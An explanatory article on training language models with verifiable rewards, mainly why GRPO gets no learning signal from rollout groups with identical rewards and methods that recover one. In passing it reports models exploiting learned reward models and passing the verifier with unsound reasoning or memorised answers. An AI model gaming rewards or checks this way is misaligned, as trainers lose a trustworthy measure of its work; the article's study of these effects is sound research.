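# Learning from rollout groups with identical rewards: verifier-grounded rewards and internal-feature proxies in language-model training

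## Rollouts, verifiers and internal features

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, chiefly mathematics and programming. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. In RLVR, the model answers a question several times, a program checks the answers, and an update to the model's weights shifts these probabilities to make the answers that passed more likely. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes repeating this process on the same questions, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

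*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the standard method for reasoning. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so it gets no training signal when all the rewards are identical. Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO), a 2026 method, tries to supply a signal in those cases with a score computed from activity inside the model.

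### One training step

Suppose a model writes eight complete answers to a prompt from Lambert's book: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? Each answer is a rollout, and the eight together are a rollout group of size G = 8. The answers differ because the model samples each token at random from its own probabilities. In this example, two rollouts end in the correct answer, 77. Three include 1 as a prime and end in 78, two omit 19 and end in 58, and one omits 2 and ends in 75.

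A verifier is a program that checks a result and returns a reward, usually 0 or 1. Here it compares 77 with the number at the end of each rollout, which the model puts in a typeset box so that it is easy to extract. It returns 1 for two of the rollouts and 0 for the other six. For code, the verifier runs unit tests and usually returns 1 only if every test passes. A prompt's success rate p is the probability that a single rollout passes. The group gives a rough estimate of p, in this case two in eight.

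The working above the box does not count. A rollout that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel gets a 1, and so does one that boxes 77 with no working at all. DeepSeek chose this deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of how it trained its reasoning models, gives as the motive a suspicion that human ideas of good reasoning might limit what the model explores. The same account shows where such checking runs out: DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its 26,000 training problems in mathematics, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. (It also added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The arithmetic below uses correctness alone.)

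GRPO then turns the eight rewards into eight advantages. The advantage of a rollout is the number that says how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct rollouts are 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

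With 0/1 rewards, everything depends on how many rollouts passed:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success gets a large push upwards, and a lone failure gets an equally large push downwards. The rows for 0 and 8 are missing because the numerator and denominator are both zero in those cases. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the result is 0 instead of an error.

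Published versions of the formula differ in the size of the advantages they produce, but not in which rollouts they make more or less likely. The figures here follow *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by G; dividing by G − 1 would give +1.62 and −0.54. A popular variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Leaving out that division avoids a bias in the gradient estimate, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

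The last part of the step changes the weights. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and calculus gives the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. Training moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the advantage. As Lambert explains, a positive advantage makes the tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. After the update, the model is slightly more likely to write the two solutions that ended in 77 and slightly less likely to write the other six.

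*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whereas a standard value function would work with discounted rewards. If a correct rollout first lists 1 as a prime and then corrects this, training raises the probability of both the mistake and the correction.

### The KL penalty and the missing critic

Two further terms keep the update from going too far. The full quantity that GRPO maximises, in the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, is

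$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, and ρ_i is the probability of rollout i under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a correct rollout by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective any further, and neither does lowering the probability of a wrong one by more than 20 per cent.

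The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's, and is zero when the two agree. Here it compares the trained model with π_ref, a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training began. The penalty pulls the trained model back towards that copy, with a strength set by β. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes this reference from the slightly outdated weights used to sample the group. DeepSeek used a weak penalty, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, so it still applies when all the advantages are zero.

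How important the KL penalty is seems to depend on the setting. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which trained models from scratch, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse, with the error rising over training. The penalty there tied the model to the snapshot that had sampled the rollouts, because there was no separate reference model. Kazakov and Javat set β to 0 throughout their main experiments, and one of their runs with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 still reached 84.0 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Many current GRPO runs may therefore have no KL penalty.

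GRPO differs from earlier practice mainly in having no value network, or critic. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains this second network alongside the model to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The advantage then depends on how the outcome compares with that prediction. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. First, the critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so it requires a lot of memory and computation; Kazakov and Javat estimate that removing it saves half the memory. Second, predicting the reward is very hard when it comes only at the end. It is harder still for long answers in which the model revises what it wrote earlier, because the first half of such an answer is a poor guide to how it will end.

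The case for GRPO over PPO is mostly that it saves compute and memory by dropping the critic. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a mathematics benchmark, PPO did considerably worse with the default value of one of its settings, but came close to GRPO once the researchers had tuned it. The drawback is that GRPO has to compute its baseline from the group's rewards alone. A critic also learns from other prompts and earlier training steps, so it can supply a baseline for a group in which every rollout failed.

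### Features inside the model

A verifier checks only the finished text, but the model's internal computation can also be examined as it writes. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each layer's list has 2,304 entries. These numbers are hard to interpret one by one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difficulty mainly to single units being active in several unrelated contexts. A leading explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

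A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activations h at one token, rewrites them as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026):

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

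The first equation is the encoder. The function f is often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second equation is the decoder, which adds up one fixed pattern of activations for each non-zero entry of z, scaled by the size of that entry. The SAE is trained to keep the rebuilt ĥ close to h and the total activity in z small. The entries of z are the features. A feature fires on a token when its entry for that token is above zero, and a larger entry means it fires more strongly.

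Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token. One feature fired on text that described or mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the SAE had learned from text alone. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

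An SAE is trained without being given a list of concepts to find. People or other language models name each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it fires, and the name may describe the feature only approximately. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fired almost only on apostrophes, but it missed some, and other features fired on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". They also had GPT-4 describe features and then use the descriptions to predict where each would fire. For the first five features in one layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

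Ordinary SAEs have another weakness for studying reasoning, which unfolds over many sentences: they treat each token separately. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found that ordinary SAE features often follow local details such as a full stop or a capitalised "The". Their temporal version adds a training term that encourages one group of features to stay steady from each token to the next, so that this group follows the topic while the remaining features capture punctuation and grammar. RFGO uses an SAE of this kind and selects its reasoning features, meaning those that are more active on text that contains reasoning.

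### Scoring the result and scoring the state

The advantage formula accepts any numbers as rewards. For example, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the output of what it calls a proxy reward model, a learned model that estimates how good an answer is. A proxy reward is a score that stands in for correctness because the trainers expect the two to go together. A verifier-grounded reward is a training signal whose direction comes from a check of the result; other quantities may change its size but not its direction. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek kept to rule-based, verifier-grounded rewards after observing that models in large-scale training learn to exploit learned reward models.

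A score built from reasoning features is an unusual proxy because it does not use the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which proposes RFGO, computes the score by adding up the weighted activity of the reasoning features at each token and averaging over the rollout. The proxy therefore scores the model's internal state at every token, whereas a verifier scores the result once, after the last token.

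The verifier and the proxy can score the same rollout differently. In the example, the verifier gives 0 both to a rollout that forgets 19, carefully checks its addition and boxes 58, and to one that answers 78 without showing any work. The proxy would probably score these two differently, and might well score the first above a terse rollout that correctly boxes 77. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences, so small ones can produce large advantages. Eight feature scores that rise in equal steps from 0.412 to 0.419 become advantages from about −1.5 to +1.5, and the highest is nearly as large as the +1.73 for a correct answer.

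## Why a group with identical rewards gives no learning signal

Suppose all eight rollouts for the primes below 20 had ended in 78, 58 or 75. The verifier would give each one a reward of zero. No rollout would score above or below the group's mean, so GRPO would not reinforce any of them over the others. A teacher reading the solutions would still see that forgetting 19 is a different mistake from counting 1 as a prime. Eight correct rollouts would also give no learning signal, because each would receive a reward of one.

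A zero-variance group is one in which every rollout has the same reward. With a 0/1 verifier, such a group is either all-wrong or all-correct.

### The derivation

Let every reward in the group equal some constant c. Then

$$m = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i = \frac{Gc}{G} = c, \qquad r_i - m = c - c = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

With identical rewards, the numerator of every advantage is zero, and so is the standard deviation that divides it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE-RL* that standard implementations set this 0/0 to 0. *TRCA* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, does the same to avoid amplifying numerical noise. The convention doesn't affect the result, since Dr. GRPO skips the division and also gets 0.

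The value of c doesn't matter. For example, giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the mean of an all-wrong group also drops to −1.

*ExTra* (2026) applies this result to the objective. When the advantage is 0, the clipped and unclipped terms are both 0 whatever the weights are, so the reward-driven part of the objective is constant and its gradient is exactly zero.

For 0/1 rewards it is easy to see which groups this affects. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared rewards is also m, the fraction of correct rollouts. The variance is therefore

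$$s^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i^2 - m^2 = m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

This is largest at m = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it is zero only at m = 0 and m = 1.

The same quantity sets the scale of the update in mixed groups. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, collect the rollouts into correct and wrong ones. Write v_C for the average direction in weight space that makes the correct rollouts more likely, and v_W for the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. Inserting the advantages and ignoring clipping gives

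$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i v_i = \sqrt{m(1-m)}\,\big(v_C - v_W\big)$$

GRPO thus learns from the difference between the correct rollouts and the wrong ones. The factor multiplying this difference is 0.433 when two of eight rollouts are correct and 0.331 when one is. When none are correct, the factor is zero and v_C is undefined.

### How often it happens

Let p be the prompt's success rate, and assume that the rollouts are independent samples from the same weights. All G of them pass with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. These two outcomes exclude each other, so

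$$P(\text{zero-variance group}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.5% | 52.6% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 93.8% |

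For a prompt that the model solves half the time, eight rollouts almost always give a mixed group. For one that it solves once in a hundred attempts, even 64 rollouts come out uniform more often than not. For hard prompts, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the chance of a mixed group as G times p, where G is the number of rollouts and p is the model's small chance of solving the prompt. Larger groups therefore help, but only roughly in proportion to the extra compute. At p = 0.01, increasing the group eightfold, from 8 rollouts to 64, raises the chance of a mixed group about sixfold, from 7.7 to 47.4 per cent.

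Putting a model's average success rate into the formula underestimates the share of uniform groups when success rates vary between prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a training set have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0.99. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives 0.8 per cent at G = 8, but the true share is 92.3 per cent. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that the error is always an underestimate. In their logs of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 69 per cent of groups of four were uniform.

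Real training sets contain many prompts that a model always or almost always fails, or always or almost always solves. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems eight times each before any training. It failed all eight times on 34.3 per cent of them and succeeded all eight times on 17.1 per cent, so 51.4 per cent gave no signal. When Koyluoglu then trained the model on randomly drawn prompts, the share of groups with identical rewards was 62 per cent with 4 rollouts per prompt, 48 with 8, 37 with 16 and 31 with 32. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.1, the same increase in group size would have cut the share from 66 per cent to 3. Training for longer did not help either, as about half of the groups at eight rollouts per prompt still had identical rewards after 1,000 steps.

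Groups with identical rewards are mostly a problem for all-or-nothing verifiers. On programming problems, where a solution had to pass every unit test, all eight rollouts received the same reward for 68 per cent of the prompts. Koyluoglu also trained an agent to write financial research reports, with a reward equal to the share of a checklist that the report met. Only 1.1 per cent of the 352 groups in that case had identical rewards, because two reports rarely earn exactly the same partial credit.

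Uniform groups directly increase the computation needed for training. If a share z of the groups is uniform, filling a batch with useful groups takes 1/(1 − z) times as many prompts, which is almost twice as many when z is 48 per cent.

### What remains when the advantages vanish

The derivation shows only that this group carries no reward signal, not that the model can learn nothing from the prompt or that the update is zero. Even the claim about the group covers only the final rewards. As *TRCA* points out, these rewards cannot rank the rollouts, but the rollouts may still differ in the steps that led to them.

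Whether a model can learn from a prompt depends on p, but we observe only m in a group. At p = 0.1, all eight rollouts in a group fail 43 per cent of the time, and the next group may well contain a success. Liao and colleagues therefore call the collapse a "finite-sample pathology". The expected reward can still have a slope at the current weights, meaning that some change in them would raise p, but this sample gives no estimate of that slope. If p is exactly 0, there is no slope to estimate, but no finite number of failures can establish that p is 0.

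A set of small training runs in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* illustrates this. The researchers picked ten problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed eight times out of eight, and then trained the model on one problem at a time:

| Average reward at the start | Average reward at the end | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
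| 0.00 | 0.98 or 0.99 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 0.99 | 1 |

The last row shows how misleading eight failures can be. If the model's success rate on that problem was near 0.43, the chance of eight straight failures was about 1 per cent. That is unlikely for any one problem but bound to happen somewhere in a set of thousands. In the four runs that rose from 0.00, some rollout must have passed, because the model had no other source of reward. The starting figure is rounded, so 0.00 could mean any success rate below half a per cent. The three problems that stayed at 0.00 appeared to give no learning signal during the run.

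A rising reward did not always mean useful learning. The untrained model scored 64.0 per cent on MATH-500, a standard test set of 500 problems. The four runs whose reward rose from 0.00 produced models that scored 70.2, 67.6, 61.8 and 59.2 per cent. So a model may learn from a prompt whose sampled answers are all wrong, but it may learn the wrong thing.

Success rates also change during training, because updates from other prompts change the model. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to answer questions with a search engine, and queries moved in and out of zero variance as training went on. Its method keeps zero-variance queries in the pool, and by the end of training about three quarters of the groups it accepted came from queries that had earlier given uniform results. Koyluoglu reports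 from the same work that only about 20 per cent of the distinct queries went from zero variance to mixed results. Both figures can be right, because a small set of queries can supply most of the useful groups once the others stop producing them.

Other prompts go unsolved for a long time. When Liao and colleagues trained on 64,000 mathematics problems with eight rollouts each, many problems went for long stretches without a correct rollout, especially with the weaker models. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,500 problems that had stayed unsolved throughout training, with 32 rollouts per problem. Its accuracy on six benchmarks improved only slightly and got worse as training continued. They attribute this to the model overfitting to the few problems it could solve. In principle, a model can still learn from prompts like these, but it learns almost nothing from them at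 any realistic compute budget.

The model's weights can still change when a group has identical rewards. A batch contains many prompts, and the groups with mixed rewards still contribute to the update. The KL penalty, if the training run has one, also applies, so a batch made up entirely of zero-variance groups would tend to pull the model back towards the reference copy and undo earlier learning. There is no such pull if the model still equals its reference, because the divergence is already at its minimum, or if the penalty's coefficient β is 0, in which case the group contributes nothing.

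*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested what happens when only the KL penalty remains. The researchers sampled 512 rollouts per problem from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and collected 190 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, on which the rollouts were either all correct or all wrong. They ran GRPO on these problems and compared the run with one on ordinary MATH problems. On the 190 problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. The researchers conclude that such problems mainly keep the model from drifting and do not make it more capable.

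The test agrees with the algebra, which almost guaranteed the result, so it is mainly useful for checking that real training code behaves as the formula predicts. One of its measures, the average advantage, is weak because advantages also cancel out in mixed groups, unless the average ignores their signs or gives longer rollouts more weight. The test also pools all-correct and all-wrong problems. In addition, 512 failures do not quite prove that a problem is impossible, because a success rate of 0.5 per cent would produce them about 8 per cent of the time.

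These 190 problems are also a far more extreme selection than the zero-variance groups of an ordinary run. With eight rollouts per group, many zero-variance groups come from prompts that the model solves 10% or 90% of the time. Neither kind of group gives a learning signal, but the next group sampled from one of these ordinary prompts may have mixed rewards and so provide one.

### The baseline is the cause

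Eight failures do contain information: they suggest that the model is bad at this prompt. GRPO throws this information away when it subtracts the group's own mean. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, write the advantage in a more general form that makes the step visible:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - b}{s}$$

Here b is the baseline and s is the scale. GRPO computes both from the group, so b equals the shared reward whenever all the rewards are identical. Suppose instead that b came from elsewhere, for instance from the model's record on similar prompts, and was fixed at 0.25 with a scale of 0.433. Every rollout in an all-wrong group would then have an advantage of −0.58, and every rollout in an all-correct group would have +1.73. Wrong and correct rollouts had these same values in the group with two successes, where the mean was also 0.25. Training would therefore make every rollout in the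 all-wrong group less likely and every rollout in the all-correct group more likely.

The simplest baseline from outside the group is a constant halfway between the two rewards. Nie and colleagues set the advantage to A = 2r − 1, which gives every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four on GSM8K, averaged over seven random seeds, this reached 73.8 per cent accuracy, against 28.4 per cent with the group mean. This is strong evidence that subtracting the group mean caused the low accuracy in this setting, where more than two thirds of the groups were uniform. With larger groups or more prompts of medium difficulty, fewer groups would be uniform, so there would be less lost signal to recover.

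A baseline from outside the group restores a learning signal but doesn't rank the rollouts. All eight wrong rollouts get the same negative advantage, so the one that only forgot 19 is penalized as much as the one that guessed. Lowering their probability also frees probability for every other answer, right or wrong. When every rollout is wrong, the verifier's rewards can therefore move the model away from those answers but can't direct it toward a correct one. Changing the baseline and drawing new rollouts until the group is mixed both still rely on the verifier to score rollouts, whereas RFGO ranks the rollouts within the uniform group by something other than correctness.

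### Do uniform groups predict worse models?

Zero-variance groups certainly waste computation, but how much they hurt the final model is less clear. Zhang and colleagues, who propose the AERO method, report a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong prompts and relative test performance.

They compared two variants of GRPO, a stronger one and a naive one, at checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, they recorded the share of problems in the batch that had only wrong rollouts. They also divided each variant's test score by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint, so the better variant always got 1. This removes the general improvement over time, which would otherwise have produced a correlation by itself. Across all checkpoints, the variant with the larger share of all-wrong problems tended to have the lower test score (p < 0.001).

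This does not show that all-wrong groups caused the lower scores. A weaker model fails more problems completely, so the share of all-wrong prompts should correlate with test scores because both measure how good the model is. The stronger variant may also have been better for some unrelated reason that both raised its test score and reduced its failures. The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence because there were only two variants and successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other.

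Koyluoglu came closer to an experiment by deliberately changing the share of zero-variance groups. His method predicts which prompts will give mixed results and trains mostly on those. He compared it with random selection in ten configurations with different numbers of prompts per step and rollouts per prompt. The method removed between 55 and 96 per cent of the zero-variance groups and raised accuracy by 0.64 percentage points on average, but the correlation between the share removed and the gain was about 0.00. Compared with random selection, the configuration that lost 95.5 per cent of its zero-variance groups gained 0.9 points, one that lost 56.5 per cent gained 2.1, and one that lost 55 per cent did 1.4 points worse.

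With only ten configurations, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from −0.63 to +0.63, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The two studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted only all-wrong prompts, while Koyluoglu measured the reduction in both kinds of uniform group. Still, the deliberate change is the better guide to what a remedy would achieve. It suggests that replacing uniform groups with mixed ones helps somewhat on average, but that the number of groups replaced is a poor predictor of how much the model will improve.

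## Ways to recover a signal while the verifier still decides

The simplest remedy for a uniform group is to discard it and sample another. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe that many later papers use as a baseline, generates rollouts for more prompts than a batch needs, drops every group whose rewards are identical, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. The rewards and the advantage formula don't change, so the verifier alone still determines which rollouts become more likely.

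### Choosing the prompts

This procedure goes by the name of dynamic sampling, and its price is all the text it discards. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, measured that price on two Qwen2.5-Math models, alongside ordinary GRPO and a method of their own called LEEPS. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Method | Average score | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
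| 1.5B | GRPO | 37.0 | 573,000 | 6.8 |
| 1.5B | Dynamic sampling | 38.0 | 1,260,000 | 10.4 |
| 1.5B | LEEPS | 39.2 | 573,000 | 6.8 |
| 7B | GRPO | 45.2 | 369,000 | 12.1 |
| 7B | Dynamic sampling | 45.6 | 768,000 | 16.4 |
| 7B | LEEPS | 47.5 | 369,000 | 12.1 |

Dynamic sampling more than doubled the number of rollouts and added 1.0 and 0.4 points. Training time increased less, by 53 and 36 per cent, because generation is only part of each step.

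Dynamic sampling looks much worse when it gets the same number of rollouts as GRPO. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Averaged over six benchmarks, GRPO scored 49.9 per cent and dynamic sampling 35.1, presumably because so many of dynamic sampling's rollouts went to groups that were never used in an update. With as many updates as GRPO, and roughly three to five times the rollouts, dynamic sampling scored 49.6.

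The Thompson-sampled curriculum that Koyluoglu tested avoids this waste by choosing prompts before the model generates any rollouts. It sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of the untrained model's eight answers were correct. For each bin, the sampler keeps an estimate of the reward spread (the standard deviation within a group) and of that estimate's uncertainty. To fill a place in the batch, it draws one random value per bin from these estimates, takes the bin with the highest draw and picks a prompt from it at random. After the verifier scores the rollouts, the sampler moves the bin's estimate towards the spread of their rewards. The uncertainty of unused bins grows a little at every step, so the sampler eventually tries them again, in case the model has begun to solve problems it used to fail. Separate estimates for each prompt would be useless, because the average prompt comes up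 only 0.03 to 0.21 times in a run of 250 steps.

With the best settings for each method, the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 37.5 per cent to 42.9 per cent with the curriculum and to 41.6 per cent with random selection. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as the curriculum to reach the same accuracy. But this comparison excludes the initial sorting, which took about 304,000 rollouts (eight answers to each of 37,970 problems), while the largest training runs used 32,000. The sorting is worthwhile only if many runs start from the same model, as Koyluoglu's did.

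He also found that the variety of difficulty within a step predicted the gain, unlike the share of uniform groups removed. Across the ten configurations, the gain rose by about 5.1 points for each extra bit of entropy in the mix of difficulty bins, with a correlation of 0.88. Ten configurations are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that a batch of mixed groups is less useful if they all come from problems of the same difficulty.

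LEEPS estimates the success rates of prompts during training instead of sorting the prompts first. It separates familiar prompts, whose last group was mixed, from uncertain prompts, which are new or whose last group was uniform. Among familiar prompts, it favours those with a success rate near one half. Little is known about the uncertain prompts, so LEEPS estimates their success rates from similar prompts. It takes the model's activations at the last token of a prompt, finds the prompts with the most similar activations, and averages the success rates of those already tried. It then sets the proportions of familiar and uncertain prompts in the batch to meet a target share of mixed groups. For example, if 95 per cent of familiar prompts and 70 per cent of uncertain prompts have recently given mixed groups, and the target is 90 per cent, a fifth of the batch goes to uncertain prompts, since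 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90.

LEEPS uses the model's internal state only to choose questions. The neighbour search adds about two seconds per step. The gain is uneven. On OlympiadBench the 7B model scored slightly below plain GRPO (43.6 against 44.4), and its largest improvement was on the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems.

A related approach keeps the difficult prompts but changes how the model samples on them. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) presents ERPO, which uses a prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random each token choice is. More varied rollouts are more likely to include one whose reward differs from the others.

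Liao and colleagues point out that skipping uniform groups tilts training towards easier prompts. A sampler that selects mixed groups will mostly skip a problem with a success probability of p = 0.01.

### Changing the task

Liao and colleagues instead make the problem easier when the model fails it. Their method, SAGE, requires a reference solution for every training problem. If no rollout in a group passes, the model reads the reference solution and writes a hint that outlines the procedure. The model then answers again with the hint in the prompt. If every answer is still wrong, a more informative hint replaces the first, up to a fixed maximum. For the problem about primes below 20, a first hint might be to test every number from 2 to 19 for divisors before adding anything up.

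A hint changes the success rate p, but the verifier still compares the boxed number with 77. If a hint raises p from 0.01 to 0.3, the chance that a group of eight contains both correct and incorrect answers rises from 7.7 to 94.2 per cent. A hint that gives away too much is as bad as no hint, because it makes every answer in the group correct.

The update makes a good solution more likely when the hint is in the prompt, but the model won't get hints once it is in use. Liao and colleagues still keep the hint in the calculation because sampling with it and then updating as if it were absent makes training much less stable. The method therefore depends on the skill carrying over to problems without hints. Benchmark scores suggest that it does, at least partly. Without hints at test time, three models scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than with GRPO. On the 4,500 problems that had stayed unsolved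 throughout training, where ordinary GRPO had barely helped, hints of every strength improved accuracy. Hints written by the current model worked better than hints fixed at the start.

SAGE must generate a new group of rollouts for every hint level it tries. A lighter version raises the level only between passes through the data, which requires no extra rollouts but adjusts more slowly and usually gives a smaller gain.

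*LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026) puts the help into temporary weights rather than the prompt, where a hint can leak into the answer. The method collects the prompts in a batch whose answers all failed and briefly trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, on their reference solutions while the model's own weights stay frozen. With the adapter attached, the model answers the same prompts again. Each new answer that passes the verifier replaces a failed one, and GRPO recomputes the group's advantages. The resulting update changes only the model's own weights, and the adapter is removed before the next step.

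The replacement answers need a correction because the adapted model writes them with different probabilities than the model would on its own. LSPO uses the ratio ρ from GRPO's objective, which here divides the model's probability for each token by the adapted model's. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the adapted model gives it 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, so the token counts a fifth as much as an ordinary one. The model is therefore slowest to learn the steps it is least likely to take unaided. Ding does not claim that the update is unbiased.

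About 43 per cent of the all-wrong groups gained a usable signal this way. Over five seeds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the adapter beat one trained with the same recipe without it on 15 of 16 measures and tied on the last, with an average lead of 3.8 points. Each score is the best of up to a hundred evaluations on the test problems, which makes both models look better than a single fixed checkpoint would. The baseline also ran without dynamic sampling. Although no hint can leak, the adapter has trained on the solutions, so a rollout may pass because the adapter reproduces a memorized answer, and the verifier cannot detect this.

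Backward rewriting also changes the problem, by stating the original answer and asking for a different value. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* proposes it for problems that a model fails in all eight attempts. For example, the original problem might ask for the larger root of x² − 7x + 10 = 0, which is 5. Finding it requires factoring or the quadratic formula. The backward version states that the larger root of x² − 7x + c = 0 is 5 and asks for c. This takes only one substitution, which gives 25 − 35 + c = 0, so c = 10. The original problem already contains the 10, so the verifier needs no new answer key.

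Rewriting needs some care because it can turn a problem with one answer into a problem with two. For example, the roots of x² − 7x + 10 = 0 are 2 and 5, and their squares add up to 29. Suppose the rewritten problem replaces the 7 with b and asks which b makes the squares of the roots add up to 29. Then b² − 20 = 29, so both 7 and −7 are right, but a verifier that accepts only 7 would mark −7 wrong.

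The same paper also gives reasons to hesitate before training on very hard problems. Its researchers split the training data by difficulty and found that problems with eight failures out of eight gave the smallest gains, and that training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full data set. A rewritten problem is therefore worth including only if training with it works better than training without it. The model also reached some of its rare correct answers on hard problems without sound reasoning. On one geometry problem, it boxed 40 without using any of the given angles, and the verifier accepted the answer because 40 was right. Any method that produces more correct answers on such problems may also produce more that lack sound reasoning.

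### Changing the baseline

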